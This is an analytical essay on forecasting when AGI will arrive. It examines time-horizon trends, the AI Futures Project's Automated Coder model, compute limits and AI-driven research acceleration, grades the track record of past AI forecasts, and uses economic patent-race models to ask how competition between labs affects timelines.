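Small errors in the starting point barely change the arrival dates. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon in early 2026 at 4 hours, which would bring the last two dates forward by less than three months. Changing the target shifts the dates somewhat more. At four months per doubling, a target of one working month would be reached by spring 2028, and a target of ten working years by mid-2030.

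The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant for years, through a range that nobody has measured. It also assumes that a model has reached the milestone when it succeeds at four out of five year-long software tasks. The resulting dates are therefore closer to estimates for the Automated Coder, when AI takes over programming inside AI companies, than for AGI.

### The AI Futures Project's model

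The AI Futures Project published a more elaborate version of this calculation around January 2026. The model uses "effective compute", which combines training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, projects how fast effective compute will grow, and includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

At first the modellers used the time horizon to set the requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they say this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster. So in August the modellers added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

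Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the modellers extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. The AI Futures Project reports Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates as an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

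The uncertain input is the present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 and METR thinks selection effects biased that result downwards. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, would move it to autumn 2027.

Staff surveys are poor evidence of how large the uplift from AI is. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised such a survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said its own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The AI Futures Project replies that surveys can still show how fast uplift is growing if their bias stays constant. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Even after correcting for an unusually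 strong model at the end of that period, the project estimates that the gain doubles about every three and a half months.

That defence is only partly convincing. The first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from comparing different groups and different averages. Kokotajlo's slower estimate of five months allows for some of this, since he partly deferred to colleagues who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

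The modellers relate the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. This relationship may not last, because revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Benjamin Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, well below Anthropic's tenfold. The modellers expect a slowdown and assume five- to sevenfold growth a year.

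All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the dates are not fully independent, because each anchor sets only the requirement for the Automated Coder, and the same model projects how fast effective compute grows. An error in that projection would move all three dates together. The modellers also concede that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

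#### How the forecasts have changed

When the model came out around January, Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Kokotajlo had since moved his forecast earlier twice by October 2026, when a news item repeated the January change and said he had moved it to 2034.

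The first of those moves came in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new tasks, added recent models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

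In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, as the modellers added the new anchors. They also clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Some had already assumed this, and others hadn't thought much about it.

The final forecasts include a good deal of judgement. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters attributed much of the gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's to a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents will become capable enough. Lifland moves his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, partly because a similar adjustment improved his earlier forecast. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60%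 and 80%.

The model has another stage for AGI, from the Automated Coder to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The length of this stage depends mostly on the feedback loop. Once AI does all the coding, progress depends more on compute for experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The August version also includes the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm helps, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

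### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and results that software can check. Developers can train models on this kind of work by letting them make many attempts and reinforcing the successful ones. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2024 but warned that it may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Real businesses are a harder test. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI manages. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, though the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000.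 Models are improving at messy work too, but Wiblin says nobody can yet tell whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidy tasks is shrinking or growing.

Naam's objection relies on data from inside AI companies. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because the people METR timed were new to the software they worked on. Wiblin and Naam both note that someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. That would leave a threefold or fourfold gap, or about two doublings. Even the full 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts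 implied.

OpenAI's own figures suggest faster progress. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These 80% values are rough, since they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. But they suggest that Naam and the forecasters could both be right, because agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

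The relevant horizon depends on how easily someone can check the result and try again. METR's rule of thumb, according to Wiblin, is that a model with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle third. A company that wanted to lay off all its engineers would need AI that can also do the last third, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to when the Automated Coder will arrive.

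### Will compute keep growing?

Past trends also reflect rapid growth in compute, which probably can't continue at the same rate. Wiblin says the world's AI compute is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print the chips grows by only 20% a year. AI companies have made up some of the difference by taking a larger share of the chips and memory that would otherwise go into phones, computers and games consoles. By 2030 they will already be using a huge fraction of total production, so there will be much less left to take.

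A slowdown could come earlier. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that developers have increased reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small share of their compute. Once that share is sizeable, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The post predicts that this slowdown will happen in 2026 or 2027, but still gives a median of three years until AGI.

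The AI Futures Project already assumes slower growth in both compute and the number of researchers. In the earlier example, four-month doublings give a year-long horizon by mid-2029, before the chip shortage that Wiblin describes. With seven-month doublings, the horizon is still well short of a year in 2030, and the slowdown means it takes even longer to get there. Slower compute growth therefore barely changes the early dates but delays the late ones considerably. This is one reason the forecasts have a long tail, as an author at the AI Futures Project explained.

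### How much can AI speed up AI research?

The earliest dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. The simplest objection is that coding is only part of research. If coding takes up a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, research as a whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c* / *s*) times faster. If coding is half the work, making it 20 times faster, which is Kokotajlo's figure for the Automated Coder, makes research only 1.9 times faster. Instant coding would make it 2 times faster.

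Anthropic's staff seem to have adapted more than this formula allows. By the company's account, each now ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, points out that this shouldn't happen if other work is a strict bottleneck. If that work took half of people's time, even instant coding could only double their code output, unless they were writing code that didn't help. Either researchers can partly replace other work with more code, or much of the additional code is worth little. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

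Compute may be a tighter limit. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and replacing researchers with AI doesn't directly provide more chips. New ideas also tend to get harder to find. Wiblin mentions an AI researcher who said that a year's work from his PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet progress had stayed roughly constant over that decade. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, research might go twice as fast, or 10 or 20 times as fast, but nobody knows which.

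The best evidence that the feedback is already strong is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. With access to internal information, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the estimate.

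Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Wiblin had suggested in July that Mythos was ahead of the trend simply because it was a much bigger model. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

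The AI Futures Project responded within days with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculates that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave that a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

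This is a large change to base on one uncertain estimate. If the gain from AI doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding in August, a company whose research is 1.3 times as fast with AI is 14 months behind one whose research is 3 times as fast. METR's range therefore allows for dates more than a year apart, even if everything else in the model is correct. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

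## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2033 or 2050. But the people who make these forecasts also predict test scores, company revenues and other things a year or two ahead, and many of those dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of AI researchers, noted that respondents expected many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts are.

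### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. They expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", Steinhardt wrote, as quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

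These two reviews disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters were furthest off, and that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's record fits the second account better. In his follow-up contest for 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU, another benchmark, fell at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he expected.

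The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 superforecasters and experts. Answers are now known for 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

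| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (another language benchmark) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is a poor result for people with such good records elsewhere. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Hadshar (2023) had already warned in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that this record comes mostly from short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, and that there was little evidence it would carry over to technical subjects or distant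 dates.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, but superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters may expect less technological change than experts do, which would explain why they were more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

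Individual participants in both groups also did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected it to be slower than it was. He found that company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts he used come from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

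| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by spring 2026 |
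| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected more progress on the first two measures than most panellists did, so most of their forecasts were even further off than his. The LEAP panel's median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

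That score comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. The four best models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a little luck can change the score a lot, which may partly explain why Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is so much higher. But luck doesn't fully account for the forecast's error, because the median expert's prediction for a year later amounted to about two solved problems on a set of this size.

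The time-horizon forecast went out of date even faster. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

Superforecasters were slightly more optimistic than experts on that question, so Todd's ranking doesn't hold for every measure. Superforecasters have also changed their minds more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20.

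The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate it. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

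However, some forecasts have been accurate, and some have been too high. Around the start of 2025, 421 people entered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. They predicted that the best model would score 40% on the math test FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity (62% against an actual 82%) and computer use (60% against 72.6%), and too high for the software test SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%).

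These forecasters predicted a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, writing months later, predicted for the end of 2026. Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated how quickly low scores can rise. For example, if a score rises from 2% to 4%, someone who expects two more points each period will predict 10% after three more periods, but the score will reach 32% if it keeps doubling.

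The AI Digest's respondents made a similar mistake about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

### How AI 2027 has done

The AI Futures Project grades its AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, by estimating how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario. It estimated that 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 its estimate was 70–90%, which led Todd to call the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

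At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event set two years in would happen 13 months late. At 70–90%, it would be three to ten months late. The scenario describes the course of events its writers found most likely, but their median dates were later, so neither delay would mean they had been too optimistic. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than it appears in the scenario. It appears roughly two years in, so even at 65% of the pace it would arrive sooner than they expected.

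A single percentage requires judgement about how to combine revenue, test scores and events in the story, and the AI Futures Project has an interest in the answer. The AI Digest survey is a more independent check, because the project's staff competed against hundreds of other people on the same questions. Among staff who agreed to share their names, the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer in 10th place out of 413, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo in 41st. All three did worst where they had predicted too much progress, which was on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on machine-learning research for Larsen and Kokotajlo.

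### Forecasts that were too early

Company leaders have missed several dates of their own. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. It marks four of them as missed:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on AI writing 90% of code.
- Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.
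- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on AI making radiologists obsolete.

The one success is a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, to which the XPT superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Another failed prediction came from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. In April 2025 he expected AI employees with their own memories, roles and company logins to be working in big companies within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be...* (2026) calls the prediction "dead wrong" and accuses technology executives of talking up their products for money.

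Todd judges the leaders' forecasts more favorably. He says that anyone who took what they promised in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's March 2025 prediction about code, which he gave six months, is a fair test of that rule. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code 14 months after the prediction, so it nearly came true within Todd's window, at least inside Amodei's own company. Futurism says the prediction "failed utterly" and cites studies in which AI tools slowed programmers down, but those studies measured speed, not AI's share of the code.

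Musk's forecast was wrong even under this rule, because nine months after his deadline GPT-6 Astra still failed more than half the tasks on a test of multi-step office workflows. Whether leaders look slightly or wildly overoptimistic therefore depends on which of their statements one counts, and the AI Forecast Ledger deliberately selects the most dramatic ones.

Predictions from earlier decades did far worse. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that machines would do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. It also quotes Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The archive lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions come true.

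Forecasters have not underestimated how quickly AI would affect the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public how AI would affect growth by 2030. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, all four groups thought moderate AI progress would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4%. It is too early to score those forecasts. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They predicted 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

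### What early benchmark results imply for AGI dates

There is a good argument for moving AGI forecasts earlier. Most groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and some of the same people also gave dates for AGI. Those dates depend on how fast they expect AI to improve, so if they keep underestimating that speed, their dates are probably too late as well. Todd and the AI Futures Project had both argued for short timelines before they graded any forecasts, so they had a reason to choose measures that supported their view. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that panels it recruited from people with a wide range of views also underestimated progress.

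The four AI surprises in the XPT provide less evidence than four independent results would, because the same improvements in language models probably raised all four. On each question, experts gave the actual outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If the four results count as one surprise, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

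The XPT also asked when an "advanced AI" would pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts, only nine of whom answered. Even complete trust in the experts therefore wouldn't imply that AGI is close. The experts had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, so 2046 may be too late, but the benchmark results don't show by how much.

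Correcting AGI dates by the error in past forecasts can justify almost any date, because the errors differ so much. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 nearly came true about five times sooner than he expected. The researchers' predicted wait for a solution to a famous maths problem was about 17 times too long, if OpenAI's proof is correct. The median LEAP expert, asked in 2026, put AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. Dividing that 24-year wait by five gives 2031, and dividing it by 17 gives 2027. Correcting by the error in AI 2027 would instead move the date later, and GDP forecasts have so far needed no correction.

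The choice of benchmarks also makes progress look faster than it is. People write forecasting questions about tests that AI companies care about and that models have begun to improve on. Companies then train their models to do well on those tests. Several respondents to the AI Digest survey gave this as a reason to expect high scores on SWE-bench Verified.

AI models that score high on such tests don't always produce useful work. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027, METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. When maintainers judged the work instead of automated tests, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to 8.

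Many forecasters had already noticed this gap. Even as models beat most benchmark forecasts during 2025, the Metaculus date for AGI moved later by about two years. 80,000 Hours explains that people had hoped models trained to reason about maths and code would become just as good at messier jobs, such as organising an event, and this mostly didn't happen. Opinion swung back toward earlier dates in early 2026. Revenue is the best evidence that the tests do reflect something useful, since customers pay for models that are useful to them. Still, revenue of $100 billion a year is well under 1% of the American economy.

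In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later, with the second group very slightly ahead. This suggests that early benchmark results are not a good guide to AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards HLMI. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, and he can accept every result in Todd's table without changing that forecast.

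The results matter more to someone who expects AGI late because they thought benchmarks would improve slowly, but even their forecast may not change much. LEAP's median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach eight hours around the end of 2026, four years early. If the expert still thinks AGI will take another 20 years after that, their AGI date moves only from 2050 to 2046. To move it much further, they would also have to shorten the 20-year estimate.

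## Why might competition speed AGI up or slow it down?

Rivals affect how hard companies work towards AGI, which partly determines when it arrives. Competition can add money and urgency to AI research, but it can also waste both. Its net effect depends on what we compare it with. The simplest comparison is a single developer that has all the chips and researchers and no rival to fear.

| What competition affects | How it could bring AGI forward | How it could delay AGI |
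|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies and their investors spend more in total because they fear losing | Price competition leaves companies less profit to reinvest |
| Choice of research | Companies try several approaches at once | Companies pay for the same work several times |
| Results | Companies imitate what worked for a rival | Companies keep results secret, so nobody else can build on them |
| Chips and researchers | High bids attract more of both into AI | Each company has only part of the supply, and each dollar buys less |
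| Testing and release | Companies spend less time and compute on safety and release models sooner | Frequent launches take staff and compute away from research |

### Dividing one budget among three labs

If a lab's speed rises with the square root of its research budget, four times the money makes it only twice as fast. Dividing one lab's budget equally among three labs would then give each √(1/3), or 0.58, of the single lab's speed. If all three do the same work, the frontier also moves at 0.58 of that speed, because two of the labs add nothing. If none of their work overlaps and they share all of it, the frontier moves 1.73 times as fast as it would with the single lab.

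If the three labs fully duplicate each other's work, each needs a budget of 1 to get the frontier back to its original speed, so competition offsets the duplication only if it triples total spending. Complete secrecy slows the frontier just as much, since three labs that make different discoveries but never share them still move at 0.58 each. Between these extremes, the three labs match the single lab if about 37% of what the other two do is new to the leading lab and reaches it.

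The figure of 1.73 is optimistic. A large lab could divide its own staff into three teams, so three small labs can outpace it only if size itself makes research inefficient, for example because large groups are hard to coordinate. But returns may also diminish because researchers try the best ideas first. In that case, three labs that never duplicate each other's work would use up the good ideas only as fast as one large lab with the same total budget, so their combined speed would be 1. Any duplication would make them slower than the single lab.

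More money brings AGI sooner only if it buys more research. If the supply of chips is fixed and three companies triple their bids, they get the same chips at three times the price. In practice, AI companies can get more chips by outbidding other buyers, and high prices give chipmakers a reason to build factories, though that takes years. High salaries can attract mathematicians and physicists into AI, but they can't quickly increase the number of people who have trained a frontier model.

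Dividing the chips also delays any training run that needs more compute than one company has, but the delay is shorter the faster compute grows. If compute triples every year, the rate Wiblin gave, a developer with a steady third of the supply would wait a year for a run that needs all of today's supply. If compute only doubled every year, the wait would be about 19 months.

### How rivals affect spending in a patent race

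Whether rivalry could triple spending depends on firms' incentives, which economists have studied with models of patent races. In these models, several firms pursue the same discovery and only the first to make it gets the reward.

In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm pays a lump sum at the start, which buys it a constant chance of making the discovery in any given year. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the combined discovery rate, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how firms pay. Their firms choose a rate of spending and keep paying until somebody makes the discovery. Leaving out fixed costs, a firm's expected profit is:

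Loury: V × h / (a + h + r) − x

Lee and Wilde: (V × h − x) / (a + h + r)

Here *V* is the value of winning, *x* is what the firm spends, *h* is the yearly discovery rate this buys, *a* is its rivals' combined discovery rate, and *r* is the interest rate.

The table shows an invented case in which winning is worth 225 and the interest rate is 5%. A firm gets a 5% yearly discovery rate by paying 25 at the start in Loury's model, or 4.5 a year in Lee and Wilde's. The rate rises with the square root of spending. With these numbers, two competing firms would take ten years on average to produce the first discovery in both models.

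| Firms | Loury: each pays at the start | Average wait | Lee and Wilde: each pays per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 18.9 years | 3.4 | 23.0 years |
| 2 | 25.0 | 10.0 years | 4.5 | 10.0 years |
| 3 | 20.8 | 7.3 years | 5.1 | 6.2 years |
| 4 | 17.5 | 6.0 years | 5.5 | 4.5 years |

A new rival lowers every firm's chance of winning in both models. In Loury's model, a firm's total cost doesn't depend on how the race goes, so a lower chance of winning leads it to spend less. In Lee and Wilde's model, a new rival also shortens how long each firm expects to keep paying, and makes slow progress riskier because another firm could win at any moment. Each firm therefore spends more.

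In either case, the discovery comes sooner with more firms. In Loury's model, this result requires a stability condition that when one firm does more research, the others cut back only a little. The extra firms then add more research than the existing ones give up.

AI developers pay both kinds of cost. They buy data centres in advance and pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. A company that loses the race can still use its data centres to serve customers or rent them out, so even their cost isn't purely a lump sum. Lee and Wilde's model probably fits better, which suggests that more rivals would make each developer try harder.

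Adding a second firm shortens the wait partly through competition and partly by adding a second lab. In the Loury example, one owner of two labs would spend 13.5 on each and wait 13.6 years on average. The second lab therefore shortens the average wait by 5.3 years, and competition between the two labs shortens it by another 3.6.

Competing firms spend 25 each in that example, nearly twice what a joint owner would. *Distributional Competition* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to the difference between private and social rewards. A firm that wins by a month gets the whole prize, but society gets the discovery only a month earlier. Loury concluded that competing firms each invest more than is best for society, and that too many firms can enter the race. The extra investment is wasteful, but it still brings the discovery sooner.

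#### When everyone pursues the same idea

Both models assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others', which may be badly wrong for AI. If every lab is scaling up the same kind of model and that method can't reach AGI, they will all fail.

If the four firms in the table had exactly the same luck and kept their spending as it is, they would be only as fast as one of them. The average wait would be 24 years in Loury's model, longer than the 18.9 years with a single firm. In Lee and Wilde's model it would be 18 years, shorter than the 23 with a single firm. So when firms duplicate each other completely, whether competition shortens or lengthens the wait depends on whether it makes each firm spend more or less. These numbers are only a rough guide, because firms that knew they were all pursuing the same idea would choose different budgets.

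Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, likewise argues that races help most when inventors have different ideas and waste effort when they all pursue the same one. He adds that economists have tested this very little, because it is hard to tell when firms are racing for a patent.

Competition gives firms some reason to choose different approaches. *The road not taken* models firms choosing among approaches that are equally likely to work but differ in cost, so every firm would like to pick the cheapest. But if a cheap approach works, every firm that chose it will sell the resulting product, which lowers what each can earn. Some firms therefore do better with a more expensive approach that fewer rivals have chosen.

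Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* describes another possibility, that the number of firms has no effect on research.

### When rivals can copy the winner

The first company to build AGI might not keep the reward to itself. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, modelled a race in which one firm makes the discovery and the others can imitate it immediately and for free, usually for a smaller reward. The more imitators earn, the less research every firm does. Adding rivals makes each firm do more research when the winner has perfect patent protection, but may make each firm do less when imitators can profit.

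Even if imitators earn as much as the winner, firms still do some research, because all their rivals might fail. But each firm does less as the number of rivals grows. Reinganum's solution also implies that their combined research can fall as rivals are added, if the prize is large and firms would give up only at a distant date. Free-riding could therefore delay a discovery even if firms never duplicated each other's work.

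In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) surveyed the literature on competition and innovation and found no prediction that holds under all conditions. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor has exclusive rights and weakens it when others may use the same invention, though he notes important exceptions to both.

AI developers depend more on secrecy and a head start than on patents, so they have a breakthrough to themselves only until rivals catch up. It may be worth a great deal if that takes two years, but much less if it takes two months. AGI could be an exception, because a company whose AGI improved itself faster than rivals could copy it would have something close to a winner-takes-all prize, even if rivals had quickly copied all its earlier models.

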